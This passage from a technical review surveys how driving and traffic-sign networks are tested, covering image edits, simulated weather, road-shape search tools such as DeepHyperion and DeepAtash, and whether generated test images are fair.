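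For the vehicle in front, the share of failed tests rose as the edits narrowed from the whole vehicle to specific colours and types. Under three other driving requirements, however, larger background edits caused more failures than smaller ones. One of these requirements was that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, should not steer left. The network failed 90.3% of these tests when the whole background was replaced, 29.1% when only the lighting changed, 26.7% when only a traffic light pole changed, and 51.3% when both changed. An engineer can investigate the effects of lighting and poles, but failures caused by a new background are harder to explain because too many things change at once.

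The 90.3% may also exaggerate the danger. RBT4DNN, which supplied the driving requirements, counts any output on the wrong side of zero as steering or accelerating, however small. If the network was already steering almost straight, a tiny change could turn a pass into a failure without noticeably changing the car's path.

Across all the experiments, which also covered a rover on a campus and pictures of Mars, 93.4% of the edited images still met their precondition and 16.3% of tests failed. The 16.3% leaves out combinations that produced no failures in the first round, including background edits for four of the seven driving requirements, so the failure rate across all combinations tried is lower.

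SeFaR's driving case tests a network that responds to traffic in simulated street scenes by outputting acceleration and steering. It includes no results for reading signs or keeping to a lane. The method could be adapted to signs, with a requirement such as "if the sign is a 50 limit, the network shall answer 50" and a tree containing rust, fading, stickers and the background. Testers of steering networks already do something similar when they change the weather in a road scene.

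### The value and limits of a name

Engineers who can name the feature that causes a failure know which images to collect or generate next. There is evidence that this works for damage. When Irshad and colleagues added AdvWT's damage to half of the training images, accuracy on real damaged signs rose from 90.1% to 95.4%, whereas ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise raised it only to 93.4%. However, a new search still misled the retrained network on about half of the Hybrid images and almost two thirds of the GTSRB-HQ ones.

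However, testing with named features finds only weaknesses that a person or a model can name. Even familiar kinds of damage are easy to miss. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026), which is about sign inspection, lists bent and warped signs, crooked frames and heavy vegetation alongside graffiti and worn edges. AdvWT does not model changes of shape, so it cannot test a network on bent signs. SeFaR's open places help, as the discovery of teal shows, but the vision-language model can add only differences that it notices and can put into words. A network might also be sensitive to a faint texture that nobody would think to describe. A search through named features would probably miss that weakness, though a gradient search over pixels could find it.

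An edit may also change more than the named feature. *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) describes how a diffusion model that repaints signs sometimes adds meaningless small text, flattens the digits or drops one of them. If a 100 limit sign loses a digit, its original label no longer applies, so a classifier's answer that is marked wrong might be correct. The model can also tint the whole of a shaded or faded sign. This is harder to spot, and a tester who asked for fading might blame it for an error that the tint caused.

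SeFaR's checks catch only some of these side effects. Its classifiers confirm that the precondition still holds, but not that the rest of the scene is unchanged. The vision-language model helps little because its instructions focus on the feature that SeFaR meant to edit. If the editor turns the car green and also darkens the road, the report to the engineer may mention only the green car.

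## How are road images changed to test a steering network?

A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, so its testers usually rely on a metamorphic relation, which requires the angle to stay almost the same after a change that should not affect steering, such as a change of weather.

### Comparing two angles

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, relax the strict relation N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)), where the output N(x) is now an angle, by allowing a tolerance t:

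|N(x) − N(Δ(x, f))| ≤ t

Suppose the network steers 2 degrees on a dry road and 9 degrees on the same road in rain. With a tolerance of 5 degrees, it fails because the angles differ by 7 degrees. If the correct angle for the bend is 10 degrees, a network that steers 2 degrees in both pictures is wrong by 8 degrees each time but still passes. A network that always steers straight ahead would pass every such test. A failure also doesn't show which of the two angles is wrong. The first network was off by only 1 degree in the rain but by 8 degrees on the dry road.

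The relation needs no recorded angle, so any road footage will serve. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, use recorded angles instead. If θ is the human driver's angle and θ′ is the network's angle on the changed image, the network passes when

(θ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ sets how lenient the test is. This version can catch a network that is wrong in both pictures, but it may also count an error as caused by the rain when the network already made it on the dry road. It also gives less accurate networks a wider tolerance. Tian and colleagues scale the angles so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, and one of their networks has an MSE of 0.06. If that error is on the same scale, λ = 5 allows a deviation of √0.3, or about 0.55, which is almost 14 degrees.

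Some changes to a road image should alter the steering. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive metamorphic relations from traffic rules. When a rule calls for a left or right turn, the new steering angle must fall within a range in that direction. Testing this relation would detect a network that always steers straight ahead.

### From drawn rain to learned rain

Tian and colleagues wrote their image changes by hand. They changed the brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, and the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. They also shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the images, and added fog and rain with Photoshop filters. They combined several changes using a search guided by neuron coverage. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which came second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by Udacity, an online education company.

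With λ = 5, the three networks made 6,339 errors, including 4,448 in fog and 741 in rain. Rambo made 4,112 of the fog errors. Tian and colleagues inspected the errors and judged 130 of the 6,339, about 2%, to be false alarms.

Rotating or shifting a road image can change the correct steering angle. For single changes such as these, Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only if the network's average error on the changed images stayed close to its average on the originals. They did not apply this rule to fog and rain. The rule removes many unfair tests but can also remove fair ones. If dimming the images made most of a network's answers wrong, the rule would exclude dimming and hide a serious weakness.

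Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's weather looked artificial. The fog resembled smoke over a dimmed photograph, and the rain was a set of lines without the blur of a wet camera. Snow is even harder to simulate because it changes the road and the trees in different ways. Their tool, DeepRoad, therefore learns the weather from real footage with UNIT, a model that combines variational autoencoders with GANs.

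UNIT has one encoder and one generator for each kind of weather. Training pushes both encoders to give the same code to the same scene, whatever the weather. If E₁ is the encoder for fine weather and G₂ is the generator for snow, the snowy version of a fine-weather image x is

G₂(E₁(x))

The training images do not have to show the same road in both kinds of weather. Instead, training combines three requirements. Each encoder and generator must together reproduce images of their own weather, and the generated images must pass for real ones with a discriminator. An image translated into snow and back must also match the original:

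x ≈ G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x))))

Like the similar term in AdvWT's training, this protects what should not change, which here is the lane.

Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from one YouTube video and 1,000 frames of hard rain from another, and removed frames that showed the wipers. The generated snow and rain therefore imitate two particular recordings. They used two Udacity highway recordings, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames, and tested three networks from the same competition. The table shows how many images broke the relation at each tolerance:

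| Weather | Network | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was by far the most consistent in snow, although it had ranked below the other two in the competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. However, Autumn steers from optical flow, the apparent motion between successive frames, rather than directly from the image. UNIT translates each frame separately, so its snow may flicker, and the flicker could register as motion. In rain, Autumn's count of differences is the same at every tolerance, so all 5,279 exceeded 40 degrees. This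 looks more like a collapse of the network's output than thousands of separate steering errors.

### Repainting everything except the road

With a diffusion model, a tester can describe new weather in words instead of collecting footage of it. The main risk is that the model also moves the road. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which tests a DAVE-2 network, limits this risk by setting the strength of the change to only 0.2. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of changing the scene, two of which explicitly protect the road.

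The simplest method is instruction editing, in which the model changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". In inpainting, the simulator marks which pixels belong to the road, and the model repaints only the rest. This can leave a visible mismatch between the road and its surroundings, so the third method adds a refinement step. It partly covers the inpainted image with noise, then removes the noise using a map of the original image's edges as a guide.

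A separate network then finds the road in both the original and the new image and scores how closely the two shapes match, from 0 to 1. Baresi and colleagues discard any image that scores below 0.9. This removed about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from inpainting alone.

The diffusion models took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds per image, and successive frames could look quite different. Baresi and colleagues therefore used the diffusion models' outputs to train a CycleGAN for each condition and method, with 2,000 image pairs each. The CycleGAN takes 12.3 milliseconds per image and is more consistent from frame to frame. A test run of 2,000 steps took 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN, 15.7 minutes without image changes, and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The CycleGAN's 2% increase over the run without image changes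 excludes preparation, which included more than 150 hours of GPU time to train the CycleGANs.

The tests were closed-loop and ran in Udacity's driving simulator. The network saw the repainted image, while the simulator moved the car along the original road. Failures were therefore collisions or lane departures, so the tester did not have to choose a tolerance for the steering angle. Four networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a vision transformer) each drove in nine conditions with each of the three methods, for a total of 108 simulations.

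The steering networks failed 600 times. Conditions close to the training data, such as a sunny afternoon, caused 69 of the failures. Moderately different ones, such as desert, caused 168, and unfamiliar ones, such as a dust storm, caused 363. Instruction editing accounted for 411 failures, inpainting for 97 and inpainting with refinement for 92. But people rated the instruction-edited images as the least realistic of the three.

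Baresi and colleagues report that their method revealed 20 times as many failures as the simulator's own weather, which caused 31. They do not state how many simulations produced those 31, so the difference per simulation could be much smaller.

They also interpret lower steering jerk, meaning less abrupt changes in steering angle, as smoother driving. In the unfamiliar conditions created by instruction editing, Epoch's jerk fell to 0.41 times its normal level, but Epoch failed in 87.5% of the track's sectors. Its steering may have been smooth because the network was hardly responding to the bends.

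Baresi and colleagues left out rain and snow because a slippery road may call for different steering even if its shape is unchanged. This is a problem for DeepRoad, which tested both conditions. A cautious driver might not need to steer 10 degrees differently in the rain, but a tester who chooses a tight tolerance has to consider the road surface as well as the image.

### Faults written by a language model

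The tester still has to think of the conditions to try. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026), in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, gave this task to GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI. It wrote about 10,000 descriptions of faults, including fog, ice, motion blur, camera failures and distorted lenses, and set how strongly each fault should alter the image. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to apply the descriptions to real frames and CLIP to score how well each result matched its text, then discarded the poor matches. They built a dataset of 350,751 images from 796 photographs taken by a small robot on a track.

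The network under test outputs the two coordinates of the lane centre in the image instead of a steering angle. The lane centres in the original photographs are known, so the tester can measure the network's error on the changed images directly, without a metamorphic relation. This works only if changing the image doesn't move the lane. CLIP checks that a foggy image looks foggy, but not that the lane is still in the same place.

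On clean images, the network's root mean squared error was about 0.105 in normalised coordinates. Pasandideh and Rettberg give detailed results for low light, rain and fog, which raised the error to between 0.180 and 0.209, an increase of up to 99%. Under the worst fault, only 31.0% of predictions were within 0.10 of the true lane centre but 66% were within 0.20, so the network usually still located the lane approximately, with less precision.

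The results also suggest that the named faults may not be the main cause of the increased error. Even the mildest fault raised the error by more than 70%, and the worst was fog that the language model had labelled "slight". Redrawing a photograph with a diffusion model might be enough to raise the error, whatever the description. Pasandideh and Rettberg could check this by redrawing the images with a neutral description. Xu and colleagues ran a similar check by passing images through their decoder without changing the style.

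R², the share of the variation in the true positions that the predictions explain, indicates less damage. It fell from about 0.85 to between 0.755 and 0.840. If the clean and faulty images had the same true positions, doubling the error would have reduced R² to about 0.4. The error and R² figures therefore probably come from different images or scales, and the 99% increase in error is not a reliable measure of the damage.

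Nor is it clear how much the language model contributes. Pasandideh and Rettberg leave a comparison with randomly generated faults to future work.

### Do learned changes find more failures than simple ones?

The largest comparison of image changes for driving networks covers only simple ones. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 kinds of change in earlier work and kept 32. They excluded rotations and reflections because even a person might be unable to steer from the changed images. They also excluded the two learned kinds, CycleGAN and style transfer, because CycleGAN works only on images similar to its training data and style transfer often produced unrealistic textures and colours.

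The researchers tested two networks. SegFormer, a segmentation network, labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road or car. The other network, a version of DAVE-2 that controls steering and speed, drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. In each simulator, it attempted ten roads at five strengths of each change, for a total of 50 runs per change. The strongest setting was the highest at which the researchers could still understand the scene. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

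Without any changes, DAVE-2 completed every road. The following table shows its success rate under some of the changes:

| Change | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson noise | 100% | 98% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Phase scrambling | 56% | 46% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 64% |

Simple changes can cause many failures, but the number depends heavily on the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the difference comes from how the simulators move the car. Udacity models wheel friction, while Donkey Car calculates the new position directly. The researchers also trained a separate network for each simulator, which could explain part of the difference.

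Many of the failures came from image changes with no obvious counterpart on the road, such as false colour, which swaps or inverts the colour channels. A test of steering alone would miss other failures. Increased saturation caused 27 failures in Donkey Car, and in every one the car stayed on the road but drove too slowly.

Computation speed also matters. If the simulator keeps running while the image is being changed, the steering command arrives late, and the car could leave the road because of the delay. Lambertenghi and colleagues set a limit of 33.3 milliseconds per image, the time between frames at 30 frames per second. Most changes took less than 10 milliseconds, but they dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6. Baresi and colleagues avoided the delay by pausing the simulator while they changed each image. Their CycleGAN took 12.3 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but it ran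 on a powerful graphics card instead of the benchmark's Apple M1 processor.

None of these experiments compares learned and simple changes on the same network and roads, so it is unclear which find more failures. The number of failures is also a poor basis for choosing between them, because the least realistic method found the most failures in Baresi and colleagues' results, and the benchmark shows that inverting a colour channel can cause many. Learned changes are more useful when an engineer wants to test how a network handles a particular condition that simple filters reproduce badly, such as a dust storm.

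Both approaches test a limited number of images. A network might cope with light fog and thick fog but fail at a density in between. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) address this in *Testing Between the Test Cases* with bound propagation, a formal method that uses the trained weights to calculate limits on the output for a whole range of inputs. They trained four small steering networks in a simulator, two on a highway and two on an arterial road. One of each pair learned only from clear conditions, and the other also from fog, night and low sun.

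The researchers then calculated limits on how far the steering could drift at every disturbance strength between those in two captured images. Without further driving, this identified conditions in which the networks trained only in clear weather failed. Evidence that a network can pass at two strengths but fail at one between them is still preliminary. A wide limit does not prove that a failure exists, because the calculation may overestimate how far the steering can drift.

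### Retraining on changed images

Engineers can also use the changed images for training. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch on two thirds of their foggy and rainy images, chosen at random, and tested it on the rest. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. But all these images came from one recording, so many test images were probably almost identical to training images.

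Baresi and colleagues provide a better test by measuring how retraining on their generated images affects failures in weather that the simulator renders itself. Retraining reduced these failures by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog.

Retraining on simple image changes also helped. Lambertenghi and colleagues had DAVE-2 drive on two new roads under each change while a conventional controller that knew the route recorded the correct commands. After one pass of training on this data, DAVE-2's success rate on 15 test roads rose from 14% to 57% in simulated fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. The paper also reports a rise from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint. The paper lists only seven failures in that condition before retraining, so the network succeeded on about half the roads.

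Some of the improvement may come from the new roads, because success in normal conditions also rose, from 64% to 78%. However, jitter, a measure of how much the car wavers within its lane, rose from 2.32% to 5.20% in normal conditions.

The clearest evidence that learned images can improve training comes from segmentation networks. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) searched for positions of a simulated car where the network would do badly and the scene differed from earlier ones. A GAN turned the simulator's map of roads, cars and buildings into a realistic street image. They tested two DeepLabV3 networks, one for city streets and one for the surface of Mars.

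The city network was scored on 500 photographs by how well the areas it labelled as cars overlapped with the real cars, where 1 is a perfect match. Retraining raised the median score from 0.82 to 0.90. The same search without the GAN gave 0.86, so the more realistic images made a difference.

Changing only the weather with a GAN was less effective. TACTIC, an earlier tool that does this to real photographs, raised the median to 0.84, no more than extra training on the original data did. Its seed images came from the same 500 photographs, which should have given it an advantage. Cars had often disappeared from TACTIC's images of rain and daytime snow, but the labels still marked where they should be, so training on such images teaches the network the wrong answer.

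On Mars, where the score is an average over all terrain types, retraining raised the median from 0.44 to 0.53, compared with 0.46 without the GAN. Both networks label pixels, so a steering network might benefit less or differently.

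## How do road shape and driving behaviour direct the search for lane keeping failures?

Changing the weather in an image does not change the road, but a steering network can also fail because of the road, for instance on a bend sharper than any in its training data. To look for such failures, testers build roads in a simulator and let the network drive along them. They measure features of the road, such as its sharpest bend, or of the drive, such as how far the car strays from the middle of its lane. They use these features to decide which scenes to build, not to edit photographs. The simulator renders every image that the network receives. The network fails if the car leaves its lane, so testers need neither a recorded steering angle nor a metamorphic relation to detect a failure.

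### Keeping the worst road in every cell

An ordinary search for failures may return the same hairpin bend many times with small variations. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, avoid this with illumination search, which looks for the worst-performing test in every region of the feature space instead of the single worst test overall. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, fills in a feature map, a grid whose axes are features:

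1. Generate some random roads, let the network drive each one, measure the features and put each road in the matching cell.
2. Pick a road from a filled cell and change its shape slightly.
3. Let the network drive the new road, and measure its features to find its cell.
4. If the cell is empty, put the road there. If it already holds a road, keep whichever of the two brought the car closer to leaving its lane.
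5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

A road's position along axis i of the map is

xᵢ = ⌊αᵢ · fᵢ⌋

where fᵢ is the value of the feature, αᵢ is a scale that the tester chooses, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a scale of 10, a value of 0.37 gives 3.7 and falls in cell 3, while 0.42 falls in cell 4. A larger scale produces a finer grid.

Each road starts as ten control points, 25 metres apart, which the program joins with a smooth curve. To mutate a road, the program moves control points and checks that the new road doesn't cross itself or leave a fixed square area. All the roads are flat, have two lanes and run through grass on a clear day, so weather and scenery can't explain why only some roads cause failures. *DeepHyperion* includes DLFuzz, a pixel-perturbing tool, in its tests of digit classifiers but not in its road tests, because DLFuzz can alter single camera images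 but not the shape of a road.

The score for a drive is the smallest value of

w/2 − d

where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance from the car's centre to the centre of the lane. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays by at most 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that strays by 2.3 metres scores −0.3. The program replaces every negative score with −0.1. Otherwise, a search that had already found a failure in one cell would keep replacing it with more extreme versions. Because the score refers to the car's centre, about half the car is over the line before the drive counts as a failure.

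### Choosing what to measure

*DeepHyperion* based its road features on ratings by its own four researchers, who judged 440 random roads by how gentle the turns were, how complex the shape was and how many compass directions the road covered. The formulas that best matched these ratings used the radius of the tightest curve, the number of changes of direction greater than 5 degrees, and the number of 10-degree sectors that the road pointed towards.

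These formulas had correlations of 0.58, 0.63 and 0.66 with the ratings. Squaring the correlations shows that each formula accounts for 34% to 44% of the variation in the ratings, so a cell labelled "many turns" is only a rough guide to what a person would call a complex road.

The researchers took two more features from earlier work on driving quality: the standard deviation of the steering angle and the car's average distance from the lane centre. A tester can measure these only after the drive. The average distance is also closely related to the failure itself, since a car that leaves its lane must spend part of the drive far from the centre. Linking failures to a large average distance therefore doesn't tell an engineer much about their cause.

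### What the search found

A single drive can take minutes, so it matters which road the search mutates next. DeepHyperion chooses at random. *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2023) presents the same team's improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, which is more likely to choose roads whose mutants have been useful. Each road has a contribution score, the share of its mutants that filled an empty cell or replaced a milder road. If the search has picked a road four times and three of the mutants did either, its score is 0.75. A road that the search has never picked scores 1, which makes it more likely to be tried. The search uses these scores for about half of its choices and picks at random for the rest.

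The network under test used the DAVE-2 design and drove in BeamNG, a simulator based on a commercial driving game. It had learned from the simulator's autopilot, which drove 20 roads at up to 25 km/h. Each search tool had 10 hours of simulated driving per run, and the researchers repeated the runs 10 to 20 times. They mapped the results using three pairs of features. Each pair included at least one measure of how the car drove, so none of the maps shows road shape alone.

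Zohdinasab (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* that DeepHyperion-CS found failures in an average of more than 10 cells for each of the three feature pairs, and in more than 20 for lateral position and number of turns. The contribution score significantly increased the number of failing cells for two pairs, but it increased the total number of filled cells for only one.

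DeepJanus performed best of the tools outside the DeepHyperion family. It looks for pairs of similar roads where the network fails on one but not the other. Counting every road it tried, it matched DeepHyperion-CS on the number of cells with failures for two of the three feature pairs, though it filled fewer cells overall. AsFault, which evolves roads that push the car as far as possible from the lane centre, found almost no failures. Zohdinasab suggests that AsFault may be better suited to longer roads and higher speeds than the experiment used.

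Zohdinasab also compared the maps with the network's training data. The table shows the average number of cells in which DeepHyperion-CS found a failure that the training data had not revealed:

| Features | Cells with no training data | Cells where the training data showed no failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral position, steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Lateral position, number of turns | 11.2 | 9.5 |
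| Steering variation, sharpest bend | 12.1 | 0.0 |

When the axes were lateral position and number of turns, nearly half of the new failures were in cells that the training data already covered. Training on one road from a cell therefore doesn't make the network safe on the others. Two roads can have the same number of turns but very different sharpest bends. When the sharpest bend was one of the axes, all the new failures were in cells that the training data didn't cover. This is consistent with the network failing mainly on bends sharper than those it was trained on, although the experiment was not designed to test this explanation.

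A second kind of map shows the share of roads in each cell that led to a failure. Zohdinasab marks a cell as reliably dangerous if this share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. With the usual 95% interval, a cell would need at least eight roads to qualify, even if every one led to a failure. The search creates new roads from the worst ones it has found, so a cell's share is probably higher than the chance that an ordinary road with those features would cause a failure.

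### Aiming at one cell

DeepHyperion-CS keeps only one road per cell. A team whose cars start to encounter an unfamiliar kind of road needs many failures from the same cell, to study them and to retrain the network. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built DeepAtash-LR for this purpose. The tester chooses a target cell, and the program searches for roads that are close to it, bring the car near the edge of its lane and differ from the roads already found. It measures the difference between two roads by comparing the sequences of angles along them.

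Most roads that such a search tries are far from the target, and simulating them wastes time. DeepAtash-LR therefore uses the early part of its budget to simulate roads and train a surrogate on the results. The surrogate is a fast model made of three linear regressions (the "LR" in the name), which predict the car's lateral position, the variation in its steering and how close it will come to leaving the lane. After that, the program simulates a road only if the surrogate predicts that it will fall in the target cell or next to it. Every road in the final collection has therefore been simulated.

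The surrogate predicts some features much better than others. Its average error was 2.1 for lateral position and 27.8 for steering variation. If these figures use the same scales as the DeepHyperion-CS maps, the first error is about one cell and the second is more than three. This might explain why targets involving steering variation were the hardest to reach. For one of them, the search found two failures per run in neighbouring cells but none in the target.

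Zohdinasab and colleagues ran the original DeepAtash, which has no surrogate, 60 times for 10 hours each. It found no failures in or next to any of its three target cells. With the surrogate, the better version of the search found an average of 6.4, 1.7 and 4.7 failures per run inside the same cells. They conclude that the surrogate is indispensable.

But the surrogate version completed only 1.4 to 2.5 times as many rounds of search, which seems too few to explain such a large difference. Oddly, DeepHyperion-CS found an average of 1.5 failures in or next to one of these targets in the same time, even though it didn't target any cell. Something else in the setup may have limited the original DeepAtash's results.

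Across eight targets, DeepAtash-LR found an average of 3.62 failures per run inside the target cell, and DeepHyperion-CS found 0.06. The claim that DeepAtash-LR produces 60 times as many targeted failures comes from these averages, but the researchers deliberately chose cells that DeepHyperion-CS had seldom or never reached. With neighbouring cells included, the averages are 4.86 and 0.95, a factor of about five. DeepAtash-LR also needs a new 10-hour run for each cell, while one run of DeepHyperion-CS explores the whole map. The tools work best in sequence, using DeepHyperion-CS first to identify cells for DeepAtash-LR to target.

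### Retraining on the failing roads

Zohdinasab and colleagues added 80% of the DeepAtash-LR roads to the original training data and trained the network for another 20 passes. They then let it drive on the remaining 20%, and on ten random roads that it had handled perfectly before. The table shows the share of roads it completed without leaving the lane:

| Target features | Failing roads, before | Failing roads, after | Random roads, before | Random roads, after |
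|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpest bend, lateral position | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sharpest bend, number of turns | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Number of turns, steering variation | 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After retraining, the network could drive most of the roads on which it had failed. The starting value was zero by definition, because the search kept only roads on which the network failed. The training and test roads came from the same searches, so some may be quite similar. Zohdinasab and colleagues don't report a comparison with a network retrained on the same number of ordinary roads. This would be useful because extra data accounted for most of the improvement when Attaoui and colleagues retrained a sign classifier on selected images.

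The fall from 1.00 to 0.93 deserves more attention. The two scores are reported as statistically comparable, but a test on ten roads could easily miss a real decline. If the scores are accurate, the network leaves its lane on 7% of ordinary drives after retraining and never did before. Retraining also halved its mean squared steering error on recorded images from those roads, from 0.0006 to 0.0003, so an engineer who checked only those images would have seen an improvement.

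### Axes that no expert has to choose

Having experts choose features takes a lot of work and sometimes fails. DeepHyperion had to drop smoothness as a feature of handwritten digits because the researchers disagreed when rating it and no formula matched their ratings. For ordinary photographs, even listing suitable features is hard.

DeepTheia takes its features from a neural network instead. In *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2026) pass each image through either the network under test or a separate pretrained one, such as VGG-16, and record the activations of a late layer. Principal component analysis reduces these activations to two numbers, which are the image's coordinates on the map. The cell formula is the same as for roads.

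DeepTheia mutates images in two ways. For digits, it moves points on the outline of the pen strokes. For photographs, it gives the diffusion model Stable Diffusion the seed image and a prompt that names the correct class, such as "a photo of pizza". The prompt is meant to preserve the label, but the new image may no longer show a recognisable pizza.

To measure how well a map separates failures from successes, Zohdinasab's thesis uses the impurity of each cell,

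1 − (p² + q²)

where p is the share of images in the cell that the network gets wrong and q is the share it gets right. A cell where nine images in ten fail has an impurity of 0.18, and an even split gives the maximum, 0.5. On digits, the average was 0.028 with features from an accurate classifier and 0.052 with features from VGG-16. The three pairs of expert features scored between 0.031 and 0.083. Features from a poorly trained classifier did much worse, at 0.169. A tester who suspects that a network is weak should therefore take the features from a different one.

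On ImageNet photographs of pizzas and teddy bears, VGG-16 features gave average impurities of 0.011 and 0.047. These low values are weaker evidence for the features than they appear, because about 40% of the filled cells held only one image and so had an impurity of zero whatever the features were. Impurity is also low whenever failures are rare. If 2% of the images in every cell failed, the average would be 0.039, even though the map would be no help in finding failures.

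DeepTheia's published tests cover only digits and ImageNet photographs, so its value for signs and roads is unknown. For signs, the tester would need a network whose activations distinguish between speed limits. VGG-16 may not do this well enough, for the same reason as the VGG-19 filter in CAGFuzz. The tester would also have to check that the diffusion model hadn't altered the digits on the signs.

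A steering network would require larger changes. A drive has many images, so the tester would first have to summarise their activations in one list. Repainting the images one by one could also make the road change shape from frame to frame. It would be easier to keep DeepHyperion's way of mutating roads and use DeepTheia only to choose the axes. The score would then be the car's distance from the edge of the lane instead of the classifier's confidence.

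### Does a place on the map explain a failure?

Roads or images that share a cell should have something in common, like the failing signs that Speth and colleagues grouped using latent codes. A survey for DeepTheia gives some evidence that people can see the resemblance. Online workers compared four images from one cell with four from different cells, and 78% of the answers picked the group from one cell as more alike. But nobody asked the workers what the images had in common or why the network had misread them.

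Zohdinasab asked software engineering researchers about explanations more directly, in 48 completed questionnaires. Twenty-nine were about misread handwritten digits and 19 about film reviews that a network had misclassified as negative. Each questionnaire showed ten failures, each with three possible explanations. One gave the feature values from the map, such as the boldness and slant of a digit. The others came from Integrated Gradients, which estimates how much each pixel or word contributed to the network's output, and LIME, which does the same for larger regions of an image by altering them and observing how the output changes. Participants could choose any explanations that made sense to them, or none.

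| Explanation chosen | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Across both surveys, participants rejected all three explanations in 133 of 480 answers (28%). The feature map was never the most popular explanation overall, but it was for some digits. Because the methods often helped with different failures, Zohdinasab recommends using both kinds of explanation.

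Feature maps might do better on roads, which the study didn't include. "The road has a very sharp bend" is a more natural reason for leaving a lane than "the stroke is bold" is for misreading a 5. But the survey measured only whether an explanation seemed plausible, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. Roads in the same cell may also share a cause that neither axis measures, such as two bends in quick succession. To check whether a sharp bend caused a failure, an engineer could make the bend gentler, change the rest of the road as little as possible, and see whether the car stays in its lane.

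## Are the generated images fair tests?

Before looking for the cause of a failure, an engineer should check that the image was a fair test. The image may no longer show anything the network is meant to recognise, like a sign reduced to a grey smear. It may show a clear sign that no longer matches its label, like a 30 that has become an 80. Or it may be readable and correctly labelled, but so unlikely to occur on the road that the failure hardly matters.

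Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, treat the grey smear and the altered number as separate problems. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the network's domain, and then check whether that label matches the seed image's. The 80 is therefore valid but has lost the seed's label. A valid image need not be realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog can look very artificial and still obviously show a dog.

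Both problems can inflate a failure rate. Suppose a classifier misreads 76 of 100 generated signs, about the rate that the latent code search reached on GTSRB, and 20 of the 76 are unreadable. If all the other images are valid, the failure rate is 56 out of 80, or 70%. Now suppose 16 of the 56 show a different sign from the one on the label, and the classifier named that sign correctly. That leaves 40 real errors out of 80, or 50%. Unreadable images would not change the failure rate if the classifier misread them as often as the others, but a search for failures tends to favour them because making a sign unreadable is an easy way to make a classifier err.

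### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, SINVAD alters a latent code, and Feature Perturbations alters the activations in a generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. Each tool made 100 misclassified images from seeds showing a 5, for both MNIST and SVHN, and all except DeepJanus made 20 from ImageNet photographs of pizza. A total of 220 online workers then chose what each image showed, or answered that it was not a digit, a house number or a real object. The table gives the share of images that people judged valid and, of those, the share that kept the seed's label:

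| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

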